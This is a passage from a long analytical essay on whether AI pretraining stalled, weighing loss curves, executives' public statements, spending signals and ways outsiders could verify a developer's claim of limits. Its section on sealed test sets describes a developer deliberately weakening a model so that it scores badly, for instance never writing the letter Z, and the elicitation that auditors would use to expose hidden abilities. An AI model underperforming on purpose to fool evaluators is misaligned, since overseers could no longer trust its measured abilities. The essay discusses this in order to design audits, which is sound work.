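|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. The difference came after pretraining, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 but scored 5.5 points lower. Scores rose by 10.5 points across the three Sonnets with no change in loss. Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

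The table also contains evidence, easy to miss at the time, that pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. Some of those points must have come from nine months of progress in the later stages of training. To allow a rough estimate of how many, Ivanov fitted the public index scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pretrained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. If the same rate applied to OpenAI, which it may not, progress in later training would account for about 5 of the 10 points and better pretraining for the other 5 or so.

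The larger model was better, but the improvement was disappointing for the cost. Reasoning training had just added more than 15 points to a base model that OpenAI already had. Altman introduced GPT-4.5 as "a giant, expensive model". An engineer who said in early 2025 that scaling up pretraining wasn't worth it could have been right about the next year's budget without meaning that the approach had stopped working.

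Ability and loss also didn't start improving faster at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration in ability, which came while OpenAI's loss was flat. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the capability index did not accelerate to the same degree, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心. A delay may explain some of this mismatch. Kaplan says loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a company may need several months of later training to get the full benefit of a better base model.

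Progress made during a plateau in loss may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability and found a speed-up in all but the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with those restrictions. If so, reinforcement learning improves the skills that companies train for more than it improves others, and a general index would overstate the gain for someone with an unusual problem.

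Loss is still of some use as a guide. It fell over the whole period while scores rose, and Raschka finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance people perceive. If loss could never fall again, and if Ivanov's open models are representative, progress would continue at about half speed. That slowdown should matter a good deal to an investor, but it should not much reassure someone who hoped that AI would stop.

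People still find out what a given loss means in practice only after a model reaches it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a piece of code was 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and is 950 under the new one. GPT-4's total loss on it, at 0.91 per token, would be 910, and GPT-4o's, at 0.904, would be 859. That is an improvement of nearly 6%, while the chart shows less than 1%. An uncorrected change like this would mean that pretraining improved more in 2023 and 2024 than the chart suggests, and that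 the plateau is partly an illusion. It can't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again and made the tokens shorter.

OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data, which matters more for small differences in loss than for large ones. If the gap between two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 1, a test of 10,000 independent tokens would measure the average gap with a standard error of about 0.01. The fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is 14 times that, while the difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Real code is repetitive and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger. A small test could easily shift the breakpoint by some months or change the multiple of seven, but chance is a poor explanation for the whole acceleration.

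Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have been trained with more emphasis on code. Doubling the share of code in the training data would lower a model's loss on code even if the model became no better at predicting anything else.

Ivanov tested this by measuring the loss of his 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three measures moved closely together, and his main result was the same with each, so he concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much. This is reassuring about models in general, but it doesn't test OpenAI's. If OpenAI made one large shift towards code in late 2025, its curve could bend more sharply than its true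 progress did, and studies of other companies' models wouldn't reveal it.

Anthropic's curve helps somewhat, because a second company found faster progress in 2026 on different data. It more strongly supports a two- or threefold acceleration than a sevenfold one. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be. A cautious reader can be confident that pretraining improved faster in 2026 than before, but the sevenfold figure is best read as a description of one company's test.

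Any test that a company draws from its own files may also overlap with later training data. "Held-out" means that OpenAI kept this code out of the training data, but programmers often copy and adapt old code. If later training data included copies or adapted versions of the test files, newer models would predict those files unusually well. Outsiders can't check for this, though OpenAI may have done so.

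Both companies published these figures to support a position, and each chose the test, the models and the timing. OpenAI wanted developers to adopt shared limits based partly on loss, while Anthropic wanted to show the drawbacks of relying on loss.

These incentives give more reason to doubt some parts of the curve than others, though. OpenAI had no evident reason to invent three years in which its pretraining barely improved. That part of the curve is embarrassing, so it deserves more trust, just as Cai and Wang's receivers could rely on messages that went against the sender's interest. The steep part makes OpenAI look formidable to investors and recruits, so it deserves more scrutiny. Publishing the curve also informed competitors, but a company that is pulling ahead may mind that less.

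Anthropic's capability scores also favor its own models. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the small lead of Anthropic's best released model over GPT-6.2 Astra means little. This doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, which are all OpenAI models. Anthropic could still have picked the most striking examples, but Ivanov found the same pattern in models from other developers, so Kaplan's main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's choices.

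Companies also decide what to withhold, and the loss curves are the part of the record that two of them were willing to show. A month before it published its curve, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but it is also what one would expect a company to say about results that reveal its best methods.

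### How the statements held up

Altman's 2023 remark was true at the time, at least of OpenAI. For the next two and a half years, the company improved its models mainly in ways other than making them larger, as he had said it would. The remark was too strong as a prediction, since OpenAI went on to build GPT-4.5. Still, a rival who took him literally and gave up on large models would have missed little in 2023 and 2024. His remark wasn't about data or training methods, so the gains of 2026 don't refute it.

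The press reports of November 2024 were true of at least one company, OpenAI. GPT-4.5's loss and score are both consistent with a model that was better than its predecessor, but not by enough. The evidence on Anthropic fits the reports but does not confirm them, and there is no evidence on Google. The reports were true only of pretraining. Headlines about AI "slowing down" were wrong, because o1 had come out two months earlier and the capability index was rising faster than before.

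Those reports were about particular models, but Sutskever's claim to Reuters was about pretraining itself. It was accurate for OpenAI, which he had left six months earlier, but wrong for pretraining in general, because Anthropic's loss had fallen by 11% since early 2023 and both companies' losses fell a good deal further by the end of 2026. gw's account of OpenAI would predict this mistake, in which people who lived through one company's difficulties take them for a general limit.

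His conference talk a month later is harder to judge. He gave no date, so rivals couldn't use his prediction to plan the next year's work, and "as we know it" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. He was right that the supply of human text is finite. But Patel and Han found that better data had been a bigger source of progress than better models, which suggests that companies could get much more out of the text they had.

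In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that he doubted making everything a hundred times bigger would transform the results. He said the field needed new ideas, tried on big computers. Pretraining then had its best year on record, but Sutskever was still largely right about what would work if better data and methods produced most of that improvement, as the rough calculation above and Kaplan's remarks suggest. In that case, he was wrong only if he thought pretraining was the wrong place to apply new ideas. OpenAI could show how much of the improvement came from better data and methods by publishing the plot that Raschka wants.

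Amodei was right, though his company's figures didn't show it for some time. When he spoke, Anthropic's loss had been flat since June 2024, and it stayed flat until at least February 2025. By April 2026 it had fallen by 10%. His statement was easier to get right than Sutskever's, because he said "probably" and was talking about scaling in a broad sense.

Altman's "there is no wall" was true of AI as a whole but misleading about pretraining at OpenAI. Scores kept climbing, from 142.5 for o1 to 149 for o3, but the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed in 20 months. Most people read the post as a reply to that week's reports about large training runs, and it would have given them the wrong idea of how those runs were going.

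Vinyals said that the improvement in Gemini 3 came from both pretraining and later training. The public index at least shows that the model was strong. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 152 the following month, with widely overlapping margins of error. A company that reported large gains from pretraining and one whose loss had barely improved since GPT-4 therefore had models with similar scores at the end of the year, which is why neither camp could persuade the other at the time.

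The AI100 panel's conclusion was already wrong about pretraining when it was published, because loss at both companies was falling faster than in any earlier period since GPT-4. If the panel meant only that adding computing power yields diminishing returns, its conclusion might still be right, for the same reason that Sutskever's might.

### Whether anyone meant to mislead

No public evidence shows that any of these speakers lied. The loss curves show what a company could have known at a given date, but not what a particular speaker had seen, how he interpreted it, or what he wanted his audience to believe.

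Honest error is by far the most likely explanation for the AI100 panel, since its members had no access to the companies' figures and nothing obvious to gain. Sutskever had a stake, but over a year he said much the same thing to a news agency, an audience of researchers and a podcast audience, and he chose to build a company around it. That consistency fits with sincerity but doesn't prove it. He also had no official access to OpenAI's results after May 2024, so he wasn't in a position to misreport them.

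Altman's 2023 remark is the best candidate for a false claim of limits aimed at rivals, because he led the company with the strongest model while competitors were rushing to build larger ones. If he was bluffing, OpenAI should have quietly kept improving its own pretraining while others gave up, and its loss should have kept falling. Instead, the loss plateaued for a long time. Suppose someone initially put the chance of a bluff at 20%, and thought such a plateau had a 20% chance of happening if Altman was bluffing and a 60% chance if he was sincere. Seeing the plateau should lower their estimate to about 8%. Some suspicion remains because a company can bluff about the limits of pretraining and then fail to improve its own.

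People at these companies may also have been less certain than they sounded. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. That evidence was about the speed of AI research, not the limits of pretraining, but a disappointing training run is at least as hard to interpret. In November 2024, an executive could reasonably have concluded from Orion's results that the method had a fault, that it had reached its limit, or that it was too early to say.

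Altman's statement "There is no wall" comes closest to a selective truth. When he posted it, OpenAI had o1's results and probably most of Orion's, but he mentioned neither. He may have thought the reports missed the point because reasoning models were improving so quickly, and that a four-word post was enough to say so. He may equally have wanted investors to stop worrying about Orion. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what his staff had told him about Orion and how he expected people to read the post, and OpenAI has published nothing about either.

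## What spending, publication and rivals' reactions reveal

A developer that calls an approach finished but keeps spending money on it gives outsiders reason to doubt the claim. Less than two years after Altman said the era of giant models was ending, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which he called giant.

Continued spending on an approach may not be a strong reason to doubt a developer's claim that the approach has hit its limits. If a run costs $500 million and success would be worth $10 billion, a developer should go ahead if it thinks the chance of success is above 5%. It could sincerely believe that an approach has probably hit its limits and still pay for one more attempt. OpenAI may also have changed its mind after 2023. Building GPT-4.5 shows only that at some point the company didn't consider larger models hopeless.

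### What outsiders can see of a developer's spending

Data-centre contracts are the easiest spending commitments to track. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. A month later, Anthropic announced it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Neither deal tied the developer to a particular way of training, since companies use the same chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and answering customers.

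A chip order placed in 2025 for delivery from 2027 reflects what managers believed in 2025, and the chips will arrive even if the managers have since lost faith in pretraining. New orders, cancellations and payments to get out of a contract are better evidence of what managers believe now, because they make those decisions after seeing recent results.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a developer's announcement raised a listener's probability that an approach had run out from 30% to 39%. If the developer then orders more chips, which it would do 90% of the time when the approach still works and 70% of the time when it doesn't, the probability falls to 33%. An order for equipment useful mainly for the disputed approach would be much stronger evidence. If the developer would place that order 50% of the time when the approach still works and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the probability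 would fall from 39% to 11%. For pretraining, the closest example is a huge number of chips wired tightly together on one site. Reinforcement learning needs this less because it consists largely of generating answers, which is easier to spread across sites. But developers can pretrain across several sites too, and a tightly wired cluster is also good for other work.

Knowing how a developer divides its computing power between research and customers would be more useful than knowing the total. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion to serve customers. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research, and only a minority paid for the final training runs of released models. Someone who judged the company's priorities by those models would therefore have missed most of its research.

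In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly disclose this division and let auditors check it. In their made-up example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power. Even if accurate, such a figure wouldn't settle a claim about pretraining, because it combines pretraining with reinforcement learning. The company's logs might settle it, since each entry would list the chip-hours and data used, so an auditor could tell a run on web text from a run on reinforcement learning tasks.

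Hiring is harder to interpret, because a company can reassign staff without advertising jobs. Executives sometimes describe these moves. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the podcast Core Memory in December 2025 that concentrating on reasoning had weakened the company's pretraining, and that the company had spent about six months rebuilding it. This supports the view that OpenAI's loss stayed flat partly because the company had neglected pretraining. Chen was admitting a weakness, which makes him more believable, although he also had reason to reassure people that OpenAI could catch up with Google.

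A pause in spending can mislead just as easily. On 30 November 2026, according to 机器之心, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. An outsider who could see only idle pretraining clusters might have concluded that the approach had disappointed. Amodei was presenting the delay as a sacrifice, which makes sense only if he expects the run to be worth something. (A company whose run wasn't ready would give up less by waiting.)

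### What stops appearing in journals

In April 2025, the Financial Times described new limits on publication at Google DeepMind in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that clearer rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved.

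A gap in DeepMind's papers is harder to interpret than the missing physics papers that Flyorov noticed. Under a blanket delay, six months without papers on a subject means very little, since the gap would occur whether the research succeeded or failed. A longer gap is also ambiguous, because DeepMind reportedly held back both valuable methods and embarrassing results.

The papers that do appear are also a biased sample. A paper reporting that a method fails for everyone gives rivals nothing to copy and doesn't make Gemini look bad, so it should pass DeepMind's internal review more easily than a paper about a method that works. If the reviewers behave as the Financial Times' sources described, readers of DeepMind's papers will overestimate how often new methods fail, even if every paper is accurate.

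### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Developers' claims about how much they spent can affect rivals in much the same way as claims of limits. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called V3 and reported that training it had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the figure is based on rented chip-hours, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that their servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Those servers were for years of research, trading and customer service, so their cost doesn't contradict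 the $5.6 million figure for one run.

Outsiders can check whether the smaller figure is plausible, because DeepSeek published the model. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. To finish in that time, its chips had to run at about 35% of their top speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which is unremarkable. The number of tokens still comes only from DeepSeek.

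A fair comparison would set DeepSeek's figure against the cost of one training run at another company. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. On those figures, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper. People had assumed it was hundreds of times cheaper because they compared its cost with American companies' whole budgets. Amodei was arguing for limits on chip exports to China at the time, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

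If rivals had believed that $5.6 million was enough to build a frontier model, some might have cut their spending, which would have made it easier for DeepSeek to catch up. Belief in the figure also helped DeepSeek attract customers and recruits, and gave opponents of the export limits an argument that the limits didn't work. But DeepSeek had disclosed what the figure left out, so it wasn't being selective with the truth. Most of the misunderstanding arose when other people repeated the figure without that qualification.

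Investors and rivals reacted differently. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a month after DeepSeek published the figure and a week after it released a reasoning model built on V3. Two days later, Meta and Microsoft, which both had engineers who could do the calculation above, told investors they would keep to their plans for heavy spending on data centres.

### Anthropic's runs below 10^26 operations

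Similar questions apply to McCandlish's statement on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 30 times as much computation as training V3 and, at V3's efficiency and the same $2 price, would cost about $160 million.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could all have exceeded the limit. He had estimated that the company trained its Opus 4 models with about three times as much computation as McCandlish's limit, and he now suspects that it used about half as many chips as he had thought. So an unsupported statement changed a well-informed outsider's view considerably, though only of the models it seemed to cover.

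According to backslashN, the count includes the later stages of training, but it may not include experiments and abandoned runs. A developer can make a small model with little computation by training it on a larger model's answers, and Nesov speculates that Anthropic did something like this with one of its Opus models. If so, the smaller model's total would look low partly because the larger model's computation was counted elsewhere.

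Anthropic's purchases don't contradict McCandlish. A gigawatt can power roughly 700,000 chips of the kind in the V3 calculation, enough for more than 70 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. The company wants its data centres for much more than final training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

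Rivals who believed McCandlish might decide that they did not need larger training runs, and Anthropic would gain if they then competed less for chips. But they would also learn that better algorithms are worth pursuing, which would help them. The statement also makes Anthropic look efficient to investors. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

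He was also addressing lawmakers. Anthropic had once supported 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it had called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most others, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That counts in his favour, since he was asking for a rule that would regulate more of his own company's models, but only training records could verify the number.

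### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Rivals' reactions to good news can be as hard to interpret as the news itself. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It kept the model from the general public and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, among the partners, along with Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits.

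Altman called this "fear-based marketing" in an interview on Core Memory. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a "bomb shelter for $100 million". The comparison was unfair about the money, at least, because Anthropic was giving away the $100 million in credits. Altman also suggested that some people in technology use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in fewer hands.

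Altman's charge was about Anthropic's motive, but a warning can be both true and good marketing. The loss figures that Anthropic published later show that Mythos Preview was a real advance on its models of early 2025. Anthropic also gave up revenue by withholding the model from general sale, though it gave up less if it was short of chips to run the model.

OpenAI meanwhile widened its own programme for giving security specialists access to its models. The programme had been running since February, so its expansion doesn't show that OpenAI took the warning more seriously than Altman's words implied. Ding, who modelled how rivals react to such warnings, notes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

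### A rumour that set 10,000 agents to work

The clearest case of a developer reacting to news about a rival came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company's researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. They then set a new model, which they had been training since 28 August, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

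About 88 hours after the first agents started, the system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The successful group contained about 10,000 agents. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that the output from all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time.

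The rumour was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, which the rumour had helped to prompt.

The two sides disagree about how much the rumour contributed. Altman said of reports about Anthropic's models, "We were curious if ours could do it too." According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had also heard about the pair's method. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Both sides agree that the effort began after news of the work had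 reached the company.

OpenAI says it also started partly because its new model had suddenly improved, and it might have tried famous problems soon even without the rumour. Its own results then influenced where it concentrated more than the rumour did. After about 100 agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other Millennium problems.

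If the rumour had been baseless, OpenAI would have lost some days and a few million dollars by following it up, which is little by its standards. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Quick, inexpensive tests should also make a false claim of limits less effective, because rivals who can test an approach in a week have little reason to take anyone's word that it has failed. Pretraining a frontier model takes much longer, so rivals have to rely on smaller runs and judge whether the results will carry over.

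### What capability trends can say about one approach

An independent index of what models can do avoids relying on developers, who may have motives of their own. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40%. Someone who heard in late 2024 that AI had stopped improving could have used such figures to reject the claim.

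They are much less useful for judging pretraining. Epoch AI's best estimate is that progress on its index sped up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI still links the acceleration to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models on the measures that showed a speed-up. Within a few months, developers began using heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. The index can't separate the effects of these changes, and several different curves fit the data about equally well.

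Models that don't reason at length also kept improving. GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140 in July 2025. The 12-point gain can't all be credited to pretraining, because developers use reinforcement learning on such models too. Epoch AI's evidence of a speed-up comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers.

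Public indices also lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, its best released model scores 179.4 and its strongest unreleased one 186.3, according to 机器之心. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI systems need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Scores may level off because the questions have become too easy for the best models.

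To isolate the effect of pretraining, someone would have to give an older and a newer pretrained model the same later training and compare the results. For frontier models, only the developers can do this.

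## Outside inspection and technical proof

A developer that compares its own pretrained models in this way can report whatever suits it. If it wants to be believed, it has to let somebody check its results or supply evidence that it couldn't have faked.

### Scale, result and competence

A developer that says "we scaled up and gained nothing" is making three claims, each of which needs a different kind of proof: that it trained a model at the stated scale, that the model performed as poorly as stated, and that its team worked well enough for the failure to count against the approach.

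Outside inspectors can check the scale of a training run largely from records, because a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for months and leaves logs, invoices and electricity bills. They can also repeat the measurement of the result if they have the model and a test. But most testing methods guard against developers that want high scores. A developer claiming a limit wants a low score, which is much easier to fake because a model that can do a task can be made to fail it.

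Competence is the hardest to prove because an examiner has to judge whether better data, settings or model design would have rescued the attempt, and nobody made those runs. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step changes the parameters, and a rate slightly too high can spoil a run even if its records are in perfect order. The people best able to spot such a mistake mostly work for the developer or its rivals, and they may not agree. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and are becoming harder to interpret. An outside auditor therefore can't safely treat a surprising result as a sign of bad work.

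### What each method can prove

The simplest method is a sealed test set. A third party collects text written after the model's training data ends, keeps it secret, and measures the model's loss on it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for all frontier companies.

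A sealed test doesn't stop a developer from submitting a deliberately weakened model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss is infinite. A subtler version, which gives each of those tokens a one-in-a-billion chance, would be harder to notice. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, the model's average loss would rise by about 0.02, roughly as much as OpenAI's models improved in a year before 2026, and the model would be about as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and try elicitation, which is further training meant to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

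A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that a document hasn't changed since a given date, without publishing the document at the time. It runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same one. When the developer later publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. The developer should add a long random number to the document before hashing it, or a rival could guess the contents and test the guess. A commitment doesn't prove that the document was true in the first place. A developer could also commit to ten different predictions and reveal only the convenient one, so somebody has to keep a numbered register of the commitments and insist that the developer reveal them all.

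Training records let others check a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, along with the settings and the order of the data. A checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training between those checkpoints and compares the result with the saved copy. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as "proof-of-learning". The checker sees the data, code and parameters, which developers least want to share. Large runs also don't repeat exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and other researchers have since found ways to forge records that fall within that tolerance.

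Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that exposure. They prove that a computation gave a certain output and reveal nothing else about its inputs. A developer could prove that the model behind a published hash has a loss of 0.88 on a given text without showing anyone the model. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million parameters. A frontier model may have 40,000 times as many parameters and processes millions of tokens in each of its many training steps, so the method would be far too slow for a whole training run even if it became a thousand times faster.

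Secure hardware is faster. Some data-centre chips contain a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which program they are running, while hiding the data from the machine's operator. Such a machine could run a developer's model on a testkeeper's sealed text and release only the loss. However, the protection is weakest against someone who can open the case. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer under inspection usually owns the machines, so a third party should house those used for the test.

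Of these methods, only replication by a trusted outsider tests the developer's competence directly. A second team tries the same approach with its own data and working habits. At the prices in the previous section, repeating a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, and few organisations have both the chips and the skill to do it. The developer's rivals do, but they have a stake in the result.

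| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | The result, for the model submitted | One loss figure | Usable now |
| Published commitment | That a plan or figure existed on a given date | Nothing until the developer opens it | Usable now |
| Training records | The scale, and that the model came from that run | Data, code and parameters, to the checker | Works on small models, but forgeable |
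| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated computation gave a stated output | Only the statement | Too slow for frontier training |
| Secure hardware | Which program ran, and for how long | Only what the program outputs | On sale, but weak against the machine's owner |
| Replication | Some evidence of competence, and the result | The developer's recipe, if the outsider uses it | Feasible at small scale, very costly at full scale |

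### One claim, checked from start to finish

If a developer expects to announce that ten times the computing power brought no useful gain, and wants people to believe it, it has to start preparing to prove it before training begins.

The developer and an outside examiner first agree on what "no useful gain" means. With the scaling-law exponent of 0.05 used earlier, ten times the computing power should lower loss by 11%. They define "no useful gain" as a fall in loss of less than 3%, together with a rise of less than 3 points on a capability index after both models have had the same later training. A 6% fall would be disappointing but wouldn't count as a limit. They measure loss per character rather than per token so that a new tokenizer can't shift the figure.

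The developer writes down its plan, including the code, data, settings and thresholds, and publishes a hash of it. The plan covers five runs, at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A separate testkeeper collects a million tokens of new text, too recent to be in the training data, and publishes a hash of that. Under the assumptions of the earlier 10,000-token example, a test this size would measure the average gap between two models to within about 0.001. The true error would be larger, but should still be small enough to judge a 3% threshold.

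The largest model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 42 trillion tokens:

6 × 400 billion × 42 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, that takes about 81 million chip-hours, or 37,500 chips for three months, drawing roughly 54 megawatts. The examiner compares the developer's logs with the electricity meter. With the run divided into 1,000 intervals, the examiner then repeats 30 chosen at random, which costs about $5 million. The examiner would have a 96% chance of catching at least one faked interval if the developer had faked a tenth of them, but only about a 26% chance if it had faked one in a hundred.

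The models then go to a machine on the testkeeper's premises. Suppose loss per character, converted back to the developer's old tokens, falls 2.2%, from 0.90 at 10^25 operations to 0.88 at 10^26, and the capability score rises by 2 points. The examiner also gives the larger model some extra training on ordinary text. The loss hardly moves, whereas a quick fall to 0.82 would have suggested that the developer had hidden something.

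At this point the developer has good evidence for the scale and the result. The smaller runs also give some evidence of the team's competence. If loss fell by about 11% with each tenfold step up to 10^25, the team's methods work at those sizes, and the trouble appears only in the last step. The cause could be a real limit, a setting that doesn't carry over to larger models, a fault in the chips, or a shortage of data. Suppose the examiner discovers that the developer had only 15 trillion tokens of good text. The run at 10^25 needed 13 trillion, but the largest run went through the same text almost three times. The limit would then be in this developer's data supply, and a rival with more text, or better ways of producing it, might not have the problem.

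If the data is sufficient, the examiner can ask the developer to restart from a checkpoint before the trouble began and change the suspicious settings. Repeating the last fifth of the run would cost about $32 million. Even then, considerable doubt should remain. In the earlier example, one failure by a skilled team raised the probability of a dead end from 30% to 59%. A second, independent failure would raise it to 83%. If the second team copied the first team's methods, its failure would raise the probability much less.

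The developer might also have had a successful run at another site, so the examiner needs an account of all its large clusters. A developer that decides to claim a limit only after a disappointing run can't follow this procedure, because it has no sealed plan to open and can choose which old logs to show.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No developer is known to have put a claim of limits through such a procedure. The closest inspection so far examined the opposite sort of claim, about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, including some information about computing power and training, so evaluators would see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions.

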